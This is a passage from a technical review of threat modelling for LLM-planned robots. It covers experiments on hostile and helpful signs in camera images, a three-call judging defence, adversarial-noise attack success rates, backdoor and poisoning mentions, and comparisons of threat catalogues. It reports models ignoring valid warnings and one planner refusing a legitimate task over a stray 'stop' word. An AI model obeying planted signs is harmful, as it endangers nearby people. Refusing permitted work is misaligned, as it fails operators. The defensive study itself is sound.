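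Even a model that recognised every source correctly would face a further difficulty, because a message isn't inherently an instruction or data. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) expresses this by splitting each message $m_i$ into two components:

$$\psi_I(m_i, C) \quad \text{and} \quad \psi_D(m_i, C)$$

The first is the behaviour the message calls for, and the second is the content the model processes without acting on. Both depend on the context *C*, so the same words can be an instruction in one setting and data in another. For example, a notice that bay four is closed is an item for the list if an operator has asked the ground robot to list the signs in a corridor, but a reason to stop if the operator has asked it to take a pallet to bay four.

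A robot has to follow some of the instructions it finds in its surroundings. If it treated them all as data, it would drive past a "road closed" sign. A database can treat everything typed into a web form as data because it never needs to follow instructions entered there.

### Trust boundary confusion

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem trust boundary confusion. They illustrate it with three signs that all direct a car to turn right. One leads around a roadblock, another is for a car park unrelated to the car's journey, and the third is an attacker's sign that leads off a cliff. The car can't tell from the wording which sign to follow.

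They describe the system as a function *f* that turns its standing instructions, the user's request $I_u$ and an image *v* into a plan. When a sign $I_v$ is in view, the plan becomes

$$A' = f((p_{\text{system}}, I_u),\; v \oplus I_v)$$

where $v \oplus I_v$ is the image with the sign in it. The sign reaches the model as pixels like everything else in the picture, with nothing to show who put it up or why.

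Chang and colleagues call it a fail-open error when a system obeys a misleading sign, and a fail-closed error when it ignores a valid warning. The second term can confuse engineers, who usually use "fail-closed" for a system that refuses to act when in doubt. Here it means that the system shuts out the warning and carries on with the user's request, which could cause a collision.

The formal definitions of helpful and misleading signs are less clear than the examples because they overlap. A sign is helpful if following it leads to a plan that meets the safety constraints, even if it overrides the user. It is misleading if following it breaks a safety constraint or departs from what the user wanted. A genuine "road closed" sign that stops a car meets both definitions, because the user wanted to drive on. The researchers checked the cases by hand, so the overlap probably had little effect on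 their results, but a developer couldn't turn these definitions directly into a rule for a robot.

### What the experiment found

Most earlier tests used only hostile text, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring everything it read. Chang and colleagues included helpful text too. They built 2,500 cases in which a model plans edits to a picture, and tested 250 of them. They also built 400 in which it plans how to handle household objects, and tested 100. A helpful message might warn that a microwave is out of use, while a misleading one might tell the system to throw away the object it is holding.

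The tests covered seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three small models that developers can run locally, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and DeepSeek-VL-7B. A model counted as following a message if its plan was closer to the message's goal than to the user's. Newer models exist, so the individual scores are a poor guide to current products.

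Most of the models could read the text, with detection rates above 80%, but they often didn't use it. The table shows how often each model followed the two kinds of message, with and without the researchers' defence. The figures seem to come from the picture-editing task.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
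| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Without the defence, five of the seven models followed fewer than 10% of the helpful messages. A test with only hostile text would have ranked GPT-5 and DeepSeek safest because they ignored nearly all messages, including helpful ones. Chang and colleagues also write that most models were more susceptible to misleading messages than to helpful ones. In this table, that is true only of Claude, so the claim may be based on the household task, where they found the greatest vulnerability.

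The defence splits the work into three calls to the same model. The first lists every piece of text and every symbol in the picture. The second compares that list with the user's request and a set of rules for the setting, then classes the visible message as helpful or misleading. The third writes the plan. If the message is classed as helpful, the third call receives only the message, not the user's request. If it is classed as misleading, the third call receives the user's request and an instruction to ignore the message.

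Averaged over both tasks, the defence cut the success rate of misleading messages to 2.46% (about 3% in the paper's summary). It kept more than 95% of the helpful messages with the four large commercial models. With the three small models it kept 90%, 91% and 38%, which matters to anyone who wants to run the check on the robot or a nearby server.

Tests with parts of the defence removed suggest why it needs both the list and the judgement. When Gemini only listed the text before planning, it followed misleading messages 36% of the time, up from 5.5%, so making a model read more carefully can make it more likely to follow whatever it reads. With the judgement step alone, it followed almost no messages, misleading or not.

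The percentages make the results look more reassuring for robots than they are. In the main tests, the messages appeared in white capitals or lower-case letters across the bottom right corner of the image, where they looked more like a caption than a sign on a wall. In the picture-editing task, the helpful messages were copyright notices and requests not to alter the image, which are not much like hazard signs. The researchers also wrote separate instructions for each setting, so a team with a new kind of robot would have to write and test its own.

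Some tests used more realistic scenes. Without the defence, a robot arm whose actions were planned by GPT-4o ignored a handwritten note about wet paint and moved the object. It also refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the word "stop". With the defence, it got both right. These demonstrations each cover a single case, so they give no error rate.

This design is still vulnerable because the judge is also a language model, and its input includes the hostile text copied out by the first call. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, messages that falsely present the user's task as finished remain a threat. If the judge wrongly accepts a message as helpful, that message replaces the user's request entirely. Three calls also take longer than one, which could be a problem for a moving vehicle.

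On the ground robot, P5 could do the listing, and the judge would be a new process between P5 and P4. That would add a trust boundary inside TB1, where the original diagram has none.

### Locating an attack at the first boundary it compromises

Liu and colleagues place a trust boundary wherever information passes into a part of the system that has more authority, even within one computer. By that definition, the ground robot has one boundary where P4 adds a sign's words to the prompt and another where P2 turns a plan into commands.

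They classify an attack by the first of these boundaries that it compromises, and record the rest of the attack separately:

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

Here $B_0$ is the first compromised boundary, *M* is the method, *P* is the path through later boundaries and *E* is the final effect. Without such a rule, an analyst might file every attack that ends in a collision under motor control, which would hide the earlier points where a defence could have stopped it. For example, a poisoned reply on DF15 first does damage where E5 accepts it as context, outside both TB1 and TB2.

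The rule is most useful for distinguishing two attacks that look alike in the diagram. In one, the robot reads a real sign correctly, but the system fails by letting the words change its plan. In the other, a light shone at the camera or an adversarial patch makes the data false before anything interprets it. Both attacks can enter the ground robot at crossing (iii) or (vi).

The sign needs a different defence from the light or the patch. To defend against the sign, the system has to track where the words came from and what that source is allowed to change. A sharper camera or a more robust vision model doesn't help, because the robot has already read the sign correctly. A filter for malicious text isn't enough either, since a polite sentence may still come from a source that isn't allowed to override the operator. To defend against the light or the patch, the system needs more robust perception,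 such as a vision model that resists altered images.

Chang and colleagues' other tests support the distinction. The researchers added faint noise to images, calculated with full access to the Qwen model's internals, and got the model to follow misleading instructions in 85% to 94% of cases. Ordinary JPEG compression cut that to between 3% and 8% because it destroys fine detail, though it wouldn't be expected to remove a legible sign. The three-call defence had worked well against visible text, but the noise attacks still succeeded against it in 34% to 56% of cases. The text tests that compared defences used GPT-4o rather than Qwen, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

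Research has concentrated on corrupted signals. Of the 58 attack records in Liu and colleagues' survey, 29 involve sensors and perception and 10 involve real text or objects in the scene. Of the 61 defence records, 20 cover sensors and perception and 5 cover real text or objects. These counts of papers measure research attention, not how likely each attack is. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as a printed patch designed to distort a model's reasoning, and Liu and colleagues accept that their classification involves judgement.

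### Who may change the plan?

For real text, Liu and colleagues want each piece of information to reach the planner with a record of its source, its age and the actions it may influence. On the ground robot, P4 could easily attach this record as a label. Enforcing the labels is harder because E5 processes them as ordinary text. The plan returned on DF6 doesn't reliably show which steps came from the operator and which came from a sign, so P2 can't apply different rules to them.

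One way around this is to restrict the whole plan according to the least trusted input E5 has read. David C recommends a version of this rule that came out of an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to powerful tools.

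This works less well for a robot, because its cameras are always reading things that strangers could have put there. Applied strictly, the rule would give the robot only the privileges of a passer-by, who shouldn't be able to move it at all. A team could soften the rule so that signs may slow or stop the robot but never send it somewhere new or relax a safety limit. That would block the sign that leads off a cliff, but also the valid sign that leads around a roadblock, so the robot would have to wait there for a person. An attacker could still stop the robot with a fake warning, which is safer than a collision in most warehouses but perhaps not on a railway crossing.

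### Zones and conduits in industrial plants

The IEC 62443 series of security standards divides industrial control systems into zones connected by conduits. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) developed the series with a committee of ISA, an automation society. IEC describes a zone as a set of assets grouped by risk. According to ISA (2020), a conduit is a group of communication channels that share security requirements and connect two or more zones.

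The ground robot and its edge server would each be a zone, and the wireless link that carries DF7, DF8 and DF9 would be a conduit. ISAGCA's *How to Define Zones and Conduits* explains that zones can contain smaller zones, so a team could also separate P5, which handles outside images, from P2, which issues commands.

The main gain over a plain trust boundary is that the link becomes something with requirements of its own. The team assesses the risk to each zone and each conduit, and sets a target security level for it. IEC describes that level as a list of seven numbers, one for each of the standard's basic requirements:

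1. identifying and authenticating users and devices
2. controlling what they may do
3. system integrity
4. data confidentiality
5. restricting data flows
6. responding to events in time
7. keeping resources available

The levels run from 1 to 4, and a requirement that doesn't matter can have none. They add detail that a line in a data-flow diagram doesn't show. For the wireless link, a team might require level 3 for authentication and integrity, because a forged command could hurt someone, but accept level 1 for confidentiality.

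Zones also slow intruders. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) notes that the strongest controls belong at the boundaries between zones, so that someone who breaks into an office network can't easily move to a substation's control room.

A hostile sign can influence the robot without anyone breaking into the system. The sign's words arrive in genuine, untampered video from an authenticated camera, over a permitted link. They then go to E5 in a permitted prompt and shape the permitted plan that E5 returns. Every conduit can meet its target level while a sign in a public corridor influences the motors. The requirement to control what users may do comes closest to addressing this, but it applies to an identified user or device, so it doesn't cover someone who puts up a sign without logging in.

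CISA's advice on network design has the same limit. It favours sending data out of the control network to an AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. This suits a model that predicts when a generator will need maintenance, but a planner is useful only if its plan can be sent back into the control network.

Even in conventional plants, checking identity isn't enough. Medam and Quinelato (2026), in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, describe older industrial controllers that accept commands from any sender. A login at the boundary controls which suppliers can connect, but it can't then distinguish a supplier who reads a value from one who changes it. The paper therefore adds a second check, on the function that the message invokes, at points where equipment could move or change state. Medam and Quinelato worked through the method on paper for a car plant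 and a battery storage site but haven't tested it at either.

The same kind of check suits DF7. Unlike a sentence in a scene description, a drive command has a fixed form, with a speed and a destination, so software can compare it with a limit. Medam and Quinelato also deal with controllers that are too old to hold a password, and they move enforcement to the conduit in front of the controller. E5 also needs enforcement outside it, because it can't reliably separate instructions from data by itself. P2 or the robot can refuse a dangerous speed whatever the source of the plan, but neither can determine from the command alone whether the choice of bay four came from the operator or a sign.

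## Which threat catalogues are used, and what does each leave out?

An analyst can use STRIDE to identify tampering with the commands on DF7 as a threat, but STRIDE doesn't cover how an attacker would do it. Threat catalogues list known techniques or risks, usually with an identifier for each. For example, MITRE's T1557 is the technique of getting between two machines to intercept or alter their traffic. An analyst who writes "tampering, T1557" next to DF7 records both the kind of threat and a known way to carry it out, and a colleague can look up the code for examples and defences.

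The choice of catalogue affects what a team finds. In the comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the methods whose lists mentioned prompt injection found it, while the method whose list derived from STRIDE missed it. Most catalogues cover one kind of system, so a robot that combines radio links, cameras and an LLM needs several. Nagaraja and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.

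### MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers do once they target an organisation's computers, which MITRE (2026) describes as "grounded in real-world observations". It lists techniques, each of which is one thing an attacker does, and groups them under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals, such as getting in or stealing passwords. Separate tables, called matrices, cover office and cloud systems (Enterprise), phones, and industrial control systems. Version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise matrix, and 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques in the industrial one.

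Nagaraja and colleagues use only the Enterprise matrix. It suits the edge server and its network links, and T1557 appears in their analysis at five of the six crossings. The exception is crossing (vi), between the robot and its surroundings, where the codes start to fit badly. They classify false GPS signals under T1565.002, which covers manipulation of data in transit, but a GPS spoofer usually broadcasts a new signal without altering the real one.

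The industrial matrix deals more directly with machinery. Its long-standing entries for unauthorised command messages and loss of safety fit a forged command on DF7 and its result. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, reproduces an entry that recommends authentication codes or digital signatures to detect spoofed network messages. According to the same page, strong multi-factor authentication isn't always feasible in industrial settings. A team modelling the ground robot would do well to add this matrix to the three catalogues in the study.

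ATT&CK is based on observed attacks, which keeps speculation out, but an attack on a robot's planner may have no entry until someone carries one out and investigators report it. However, version 20 added AI-focused techniques to the Enterprise matrix, along with a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has the same structure as ATT&CK but covers attacks on AI systems. In version 2026.07, 14 of its 16 tactics have a cross-reference to an ATT&CK tactic. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack tailored to it.

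Each ATLAS technique has a maturity label of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. The catalogue can therefore include attacks that researchers have shown to work but criminals may not yet have used, which helps with a technology as new as LLM planners.

In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with an emphasis on LLMs and agents. They thank 16 organisations, most of them banks, consultancies, and software and security firms. Siemens is the only one known mainly for industrial equipment. This mix may partly explain why the project's first exercises simulated prompt injection against company chatbots.

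AML.T0041, Physical Environment Access, is the entry most relevant to a robot. It covers an attacker who influences a model by changing the environment its data comes from, for example by putting up a sign in front of E3.

ATLAS is much less useful for the part of a robot that turns plans into movement. Its entry for consequences outside the attacked system, AML.T0048, has five subdivisions, none of them for bodily injury: financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, harm to users, and theft of AI intellectual property. The example under societal harm is children's exposure to vulgar content, and the description of user harm mentions money and reputation. To record that a robot could crush a warehouse worker's hand, an analyst has to use the general code and describe the injury in words.

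### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten main security risks in web applications. Its LLM list also consists of risks, and according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, each entry sets out attack scenarios and mitigations. Unlike an ATT&CK technique, a risk can be a mistake by the designers. "Excessive agency", for example, means that an LLM can do more than its job requires.

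The third edition of OWASP's list came out on 4 August 2026. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, even though there are relatively few recorded cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti (2026), a security vendor, reports that OWASP analysed a collection of real incidents for the first time and found that they didn't always match the practitioners' vote. The list is still based on that vote.

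For the ground robot, the most useful change is to the prompt injection entry, which Invicti says now covers cross-modal attacks. These pass from one kind of input to another, as when words in a camera image end up in a text prompt.

The ranking is a poor guide to which threats matter most for a robot. Improper output handling, which means passing on a model's output without checking it, came last of the ten, but on the ground robot it lets a dangerous speed in E5's plan reach the wheels through P3 and P2.

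OWASP also renumbers the list with each edition, so the same code can mean different things in different studies.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Improper output handling | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |
| Unbounded consumption (in 2023, model denial of service) | LLM04 | LLM10 | LLM06 |

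Nagaraja and colleagues published in April 2026 but used the 2025 numbering, in which LLM06 is excessive agency. In the current edition, that code refers to unbounded consumption, which is about runaway computing costs. Writing the year after the code, as in LLM06:2025, avoids the confusion.

### Conventional, adversarial and conversational threats

Nagaraja and colleagues use three catalogues, one for each category of threat. Conventional cyber threats, such as stolen passwords and intercepted traffic, come from ATT&CK. Adversarial threats, such as an image altered to fool a vision model, come from ATLAS. Conversational threats, which work through an LLM's input, come from the OWASP list.

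The grouping originated in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, which Nagaraja and Bahsi presented at a security conference in 2025. They model an assistant that uses medical records to answer questions from patients and doctors. They added the conversational category to separate prompt injection and similar attacks from the broader set of attacks on machine learning.

They also compared the ten OWASP risks of the time with ATLAS and found equivalents for all except insecure output handling, excessive agency and overreliance. This is probably because ATLAS describes what attackers do, while these three risks describe what designers or users fail to do. ATLAS now has an entry for attackers who invoke an AI agent's tools, which is close to excessive agency, but it still describes the attacker's action rather than the decision to give the agent so many tools.

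The healthcare study added two of the missing risks to its list but left out overreliance because it assumed the LLM's answers were trustworthy. The robot study makes the opposite assumption and treats E5 as untrusted.

The three categories are easy to explain to a mixed team of robotics, machine-learning and security engineers, but they don't divide the diagram into three areas. All three occur at crossing (v). An attacker might alter commands on the wireless link (conventional), distort the sensor data on DF9 (adversarial), or exploit a sign whose words the robot's camera captures and sends on (conversational). An attack can also change category as it moves through the system. Hostile content in an image is a perception problem until P5 turns it into text, when it becomes a conversational one.

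Nagaraja and colleagues give no catalogue entry for some attacks. For the attack that inserts hardware into the robot's camera cable, for example, they cite only the researchers who demonstrated it.

### Catalogues for hardware, agents, machine learning and privacy

A team could have found the camera-cable attack in EMB3D, MITRE's catalogue of threats to embedded devices. The team notes which properties its device has, such as a debug port or removable memory, and EMB3D lists the threats that follow from each. These include intercepting data on the connection between a processor and a peripheral. EMB3D would help a team break P6 into parts, as Liebl and colleagues recommend, but it covers devices and doesn't deal with an LLM that returns a well-formed but dangerous plan.

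In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, meaning AI systems that act through tools with little supervision. Each entry is again a risk. The first, agent goal hijack, covers a sign that changes the robot's destination. The list is mainly about software agents that use tools such as email accounts and databases, so it gives little help with a robot's speed or stopping distance. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has since announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems.

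The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, last revised in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which the attack takes place. An adversarial patch in front of the robot's camera is an evasion attack in NIST's terms. The taxonomy is useful for settling terminology, but it covers attacks on models and leaves out how a model's wrong output affects the rest of a machine.

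LINDDUN, developed by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, is a privacy counterpart to STRIDE. Each entry is a kind of privacy threat, such as linking separate pieces of data to the same person. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that their STRIDE analysis doesn't cover such threats and that covering them would require a framework like LINDDUN. On the ground robot, E3 films everyone who walks through the site, and an employer could use the footage to piece together a worker's movements without breaking any security control.

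LINDDUN and STRIDE can conflict, because STRIDE lists being able to deny an action as a threat, while LINDDUN lists being unable to deny one. For example, signed sensor records would help investigators after a collision, but they would also be lasting evidence of who was standing where. LINDDUN does not cover physical harm.

MAESTRO is a framework for systems of AI agents, published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025. It divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the network of agents and users around it, and an analyst looks for threats in each. A poisoned reply from E4 would probably belong in the data layer. No layer is devoted to sensors and motors.

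### PHANTOM-B

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 as an equivalent of STRIDE for LLMs. Its letters stand for eight threats, and the last column applies each one to the ground robot.

| Threat | What it covers | On the ground robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Input that the model takes as instructions | A sign's words change the plan |
| Hallucination | Output that contradicts facts, arithmetic or common sense | The plan uses an aisle that doesn't exist |
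| Anthropomorphization | Treating the model as if it had intentions or a conscience | The team expects E5 to obey a rule because a person would |
| Non-explainability | No reliable account of why the model gave an answer | Nobody can establish why the robot took a detour |
| Training issues | Bad training data, by accident or sabotage | E5 misbehaves when a particular phrase appears |
| Over-reliance | Accepting the model's output without oversight | P2 carries out a plan that nothing has checked |
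| Missing security engineering | Neglect of ordinary security work | P1 has weak logins |
| Biases | Skewed output from the data or the tuning | E5 misreads requests in some dialects |

PHANTOM-B applies only to the LLM and the software that calls it, which on the ground robot means E5, P3 and P4, so the team still has to use STRIDE on the whole system. The list is for people who use a model, not those who train one. It leaves out defences because they change faster than the threats.

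Shostack intends the eight items in PHANTOM-B as prompts for finding specific problems, not as categories for sorting them. Seven of the items can cause trouble without an attacker, which makes the list broader than most security lists. It also covers attacks on E5's training, which Nagaraja and colleagues exclude. Shostack agrees that a customer can't change the training data, but suggests considering its quality when choosing a model. He cites research that found around 250 documents were enough to poison models of widely varying sizes.

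His white paper also compares PHANTOM-B with six alternatives. "Uniqueness" seems to mean how little a list's entries overlap with each other or with other lists.

| List | Detail | Uniqueness | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Best suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHANTOM-B | Low | High | Low | Low | LLM users |
| Google SAIF | High | High | Medium | Low | LLM engineers |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLMs | High | Low | Low | Medium | Developers |
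| AI Exchange | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Data scientists |
| ATLAS | High | Medium | High | High | LLM users |
| BIML's risk analysis for LLMs | High | High | High | High | LLM trainers |
| MAESTRO | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | Very high | High | Not evaluated |

These scores are the opinions of Adam Shostack, who created PHANTOM-B, and he gives no measurements to support them. They don't always favour PHANTOM-B. He scores Google's SAIF as equally easy to use and much more detailed, though somewhat harder to learn. The MAESTRO row deserves less weight. Shostack rates MAESTRO very hard to learn but leaves most of the row blank, explaining that it doesn't follow his own four-question framework.

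One of his criticisms of OWASP is that two entries on the 2025 list, sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, are both cases of STRIDE's information disclosure. The 2026 list still has two similar entries, the second now called hidden context exposure.

### Twelve places where an attack can enter

All of these lists describe a threat mainly by what kind of threat it is. Liu and colleagues instead classify an attack by the first boundary it compromises, which they call the attack surface. They distinguish twelve attack surfaces.

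| Code | Attack surface | What the attacker corrupts first | On the ground robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AS01 | Model, data and supply chain | Training data, a model or a component, before deployment | E5's training, which the study excludes |
| AS02 | User instruction | The task, through the channel that has authority to set it | DF1 |
| AS03 | Context and memory | Other text the model reads, such as history, documents and tool replies | D1, DF4, DF15 |
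| AS04 | Physical semantic environment | Real words or symbols in the scene, which the robot reads correctly | A sign in E2 |
| AS05 | Perception and sensors | The raw signal, such as pixels, sound or lidar | DF9, DF11, DF13 |
| AS06 | World state | The structured description of the scene or of the robot itself | P5's output, DF8 |
| AS07 | Reasoning | The model's internal reasoning | Inside E5 |
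| AS08 | Task planning | The goal, the plan or the route | The plan while P3 or P2 holds it |
| AS09 | Actions, code, tools and skills | The form of the plan that software can execute | D2, and P2's commands |
| AS10 | Middleware, network and outside services | Messages, identities, credentials or remote services | The links that carry DF5 to DF9 |
| AS11 | Other robots | Information from another robot or from shared memory | None, as there is only one robot |
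| AS12 | Execution control | Movement, stopping or availability | The controller in P6 |

The twelve entries form five layers. AS01 covers the supply chain, AS02 to AS06 incoming information, AS07 to AS09 reasoning and decision-making, AS10 and AS11 infrastructure and collaboration, and AS12 physical execution.

Liu and colleagues record where an attack enters separately from its method because neither determines the other. Prompt injection can come from the operator (AS02), a retrieved document (AS03), a sign (AS04) or another robot (AS11), and a team would put the defence in a different place for each. Altered pixels, false lidar signals and loud noises are different methods of attack that all enter at AS05.

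The scheme needs firm rules for classifying attacks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and later sets off with a trigger. Liu and colleagues always file backdoors under AS01, even if the trigger is an object in front of the camera, because the damage is done in training. They reserve AS12 for attacks that directly control movement or stop the robot from working.

Another survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), takes the more usual approach of sorting attacks by method. Its categories are jailbreaks (getting a model to drop its safety rules), backdoors and prompt injection, and it covers only the robot's planning layer. Sorting by method makes it easy to compare one jailbreak with another, but gives an analyst less help in deciding which data flow in a diagram to examine.

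The twelve surfaces come from a survey of research up to 15 August 2026. Unlike ATT&CK and ATLAS, they have no organisation committed to updating them and no library of defences attached to each code.

### One hostile sign in four codings

Suppose an attacker puts up a sign in view of E3 that directs the robot into a restricted area. The words reach E5 in the prompt and change the plan, even though nobody tampers with the camera or its video. The table lists the codes for this attack and for an adversarial patch that makes P5 miss a barrier.

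| Scheme | Readable sign | Adversarial patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRIDE | Tampering or spoofing | Tampering or spoofing |
| ATLAS | AML.T0041 (Physical Environment Access), AML.T0051.001 (Indirect prompt injection) | AML.T0041, AML.T0043 (Craft Adversarial Data) |
| OWASP, 2026 | LLM01 (Prompt injection) | No clear entry |
| Twelve surfaces | AS04 | AS05 |

The sign counts as a prompt injection under both ATLAS and OWASP. ATLAS and the twelve surfaces both place its origin in the physical world. Its STRIDE category is the least settled, because Nagaraja and colleagues code visual prompt injection through E3 as tampering but elsewhere in the paper treat deceptive signs as spoofing of the environment (E2).

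Neither label fits well. The video reaches P5 exactly as the camera recorded it, so nobody has tampered with the data flow, and the sign really is there, so the scene isn't false. The problem is that a stranger's words can direct a robot, which sounds most like elevation of privilege. But that category isn't available for E5, because the diagram shows it as an external entity. In the healthcare study, the LLM ran on the organisation's own computers, so Nagaraja and Bahsi drew it as a process, partly so that they could consider elevation of privilege. The categories an analyst can use for the sign therefore depend on who runs the model.

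Coding this attack in ATLAS takes two entries, indirect prompt injection and Physical Environment Access. The first is defined with databases and websites as examples and doesn't mention physical scenes, while the second doesn't mention instructions. Nagaraja and colleagues also assign AML.T0043 to the attack's perception stage. That technique fits a patch better than a legible sign, because ATLAS defines it as modifying an input to get a desired effect and lists it only for predictive AI, not for generative models or agents.

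OWASP's code gives the least information about the route. LLM01 applies whether the operator types the hostile words, E4 returns them in a reply, or they are on a wall. The twelve surfaces have a separate code for each case (AS02, AS03 and AS04), but AS04 alone doesn't identify the method or which camera captured the sign. If the robot's own camera captured it, every code in the table would stay the same, although the words would enter at crossing (vi) and reach P5 over DF9.

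ATLAS codes can be just as coarse for other sensors. Nagaraja and colleagues assign one sub-technique, manual modification of data, to misleading scenes, false obstacles in lidar readings and sound that disturbs the robot's motion sensor. A team would need different equipment to defend against each.

The codes also don't describe what the robot does next. A useful record of the sign would include the crossing, the surface, the ATLAS and OWASP codes with their versions, and a plain sentence about the physical result, such as "robot enters area where people work on foot".

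### From prompt to motor

Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK Enterprise, ATLAS and the OWASP list each address one layer of the robot, and that none captures how the layers interact. In the sign example, ATLAS and OWASP cover the sign's effect on E5, and OWASP's improper output handling entry covers the failure of P3 and P2 to check the plan. ATT&CK covers the wireless link, but here the link works as intended and delivers a genuine command. None of the three catalogues covers the wheel movement that follows.

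The conclusion applies to the three catalogues they used. The industrial matrix and EMB3D would fill some of the gaps around P6, but they still wouldn't show that a sentence on a wall and a movement in a restricted area belong to the same attack, because a catalogue lists techniques one at a time. Physical harm also depends on circumstances that a general list can't include. For example, Huang and colleagues note that a command to move forward is safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

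Using several catalogues takes a lot of work. The Enterprise matrix alone has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so checking each one against the 14 flows in the six crossings would take almost 10,000 checks. In practice, analysts pick the entries that look relevant, so the result depends on their experience. Nagaraja and colleagues also had to merge entries that described the same threat. Otherwise, one intercepted message could appear as several threats and make a crossing look more dangerous than it is.

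Updates can also make the catalogues inconsistent. In April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026), MITRE split ATT&CK's Enterprise tactic for evading defences into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The July ATLAS data still had a single Defense Evasion tactic, with a cross-reference to the old ATT&CK code. MITRE maintains both catalogues, but a team that adds OWASP's lists has to maintain the links between those lists and MITRE's catalogues itself.

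## How are threats found at each crossing and traced to a physical action?

Threat catalogues describe what attackers do, but an analyst also needs an order in which to search the diagram. With STRIDE, the analyst can examine each part of the diagram on its own (STRIDE-per-element) or examine two parts together with the data that passes between them (STRIDE-per-interaction). Nagaraja and colleagues apply a version of STRIDE-per-interaction to the ground robot's six crossings, then trace three attacks from their entry points to the robot's movement.

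### One element at a time

STRIDE-per-element uses a fixed table that shows which threats apply to each type of element. The analyst looks up the type of each element in the diagram and considers every threat ticked for it. The last two columns below apply the table to the ground robot.

| Element type | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege | Number in the diagram | Pairs |
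| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External entity | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 5 | 10 |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 | 36 |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 26 | 78 |
| Data store | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 | 12 |
| Total | | | | | | | 40 | 136 |

The 40 elements produce 136 pairs of an element and a threat type. Each pair is a question, such as whether anyone could tamper with the safety rules in D3, and the answer can be several threats or none. Tampering with P1, for example, covers hostile instructions typed by a user, hostile instructions hidden in an uploaded file, and malformed text that makes the server run a command.

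Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats in a diagram it describes as tiny, but many pairs turn out not to matter. Its example is a component that serves every program equally, so it makes no difference which one is calling. The method includes trees of ready-made threats to help analysts get from a pair to a concrete threat. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, explains that the analyst works through the relevant tree and drops whatever the team's stated assumptions rule out.

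Published versions of the table differ on whether repudiation applies to data stores. Nagaraja and colleagues include it, but Microsoft's 2006 version and the one that Scandariato and colleagues use do not. The likely reason, given in Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), is that repudiation matters for stores that are logs, because someone who can delete the log can deny what it recorded. In a passage he later cut from his textbook, Shostack mentions an old rule that counts 3.5 threats for each data store. Leaving repudiation out would reduce the robot's total to 133, which is arguably the better figure because none of its three stores is meant as a log.

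The same passage gives a shortcut of about five threats per element, which Shostack says matches the number of ticks in the charts. For this robot, the shortcut gives 200 threats, but the table has fewer, averaging 3.4 per element, because most of the diagram's elements are data flows, which have three ticks each.

According to Shostack's 2008 paper, two Microsoft engineers derived the table from vulnerabilities in existing software, and it concentrates on problems for which Microsoft issues updates. He does not claim that it applies everywhere, and he expects other organisations to extend it. One gap he mentions is information disclosure by an external entity, which would cover some privacy problems. On the ground robot, an example is an LLM provider that keeps the operator's prompts and later exposes them. The table has no tick for this threat under E5, so an analyst has to find it through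 the outgoing prompt on DF5.

### Two elements and the data between them

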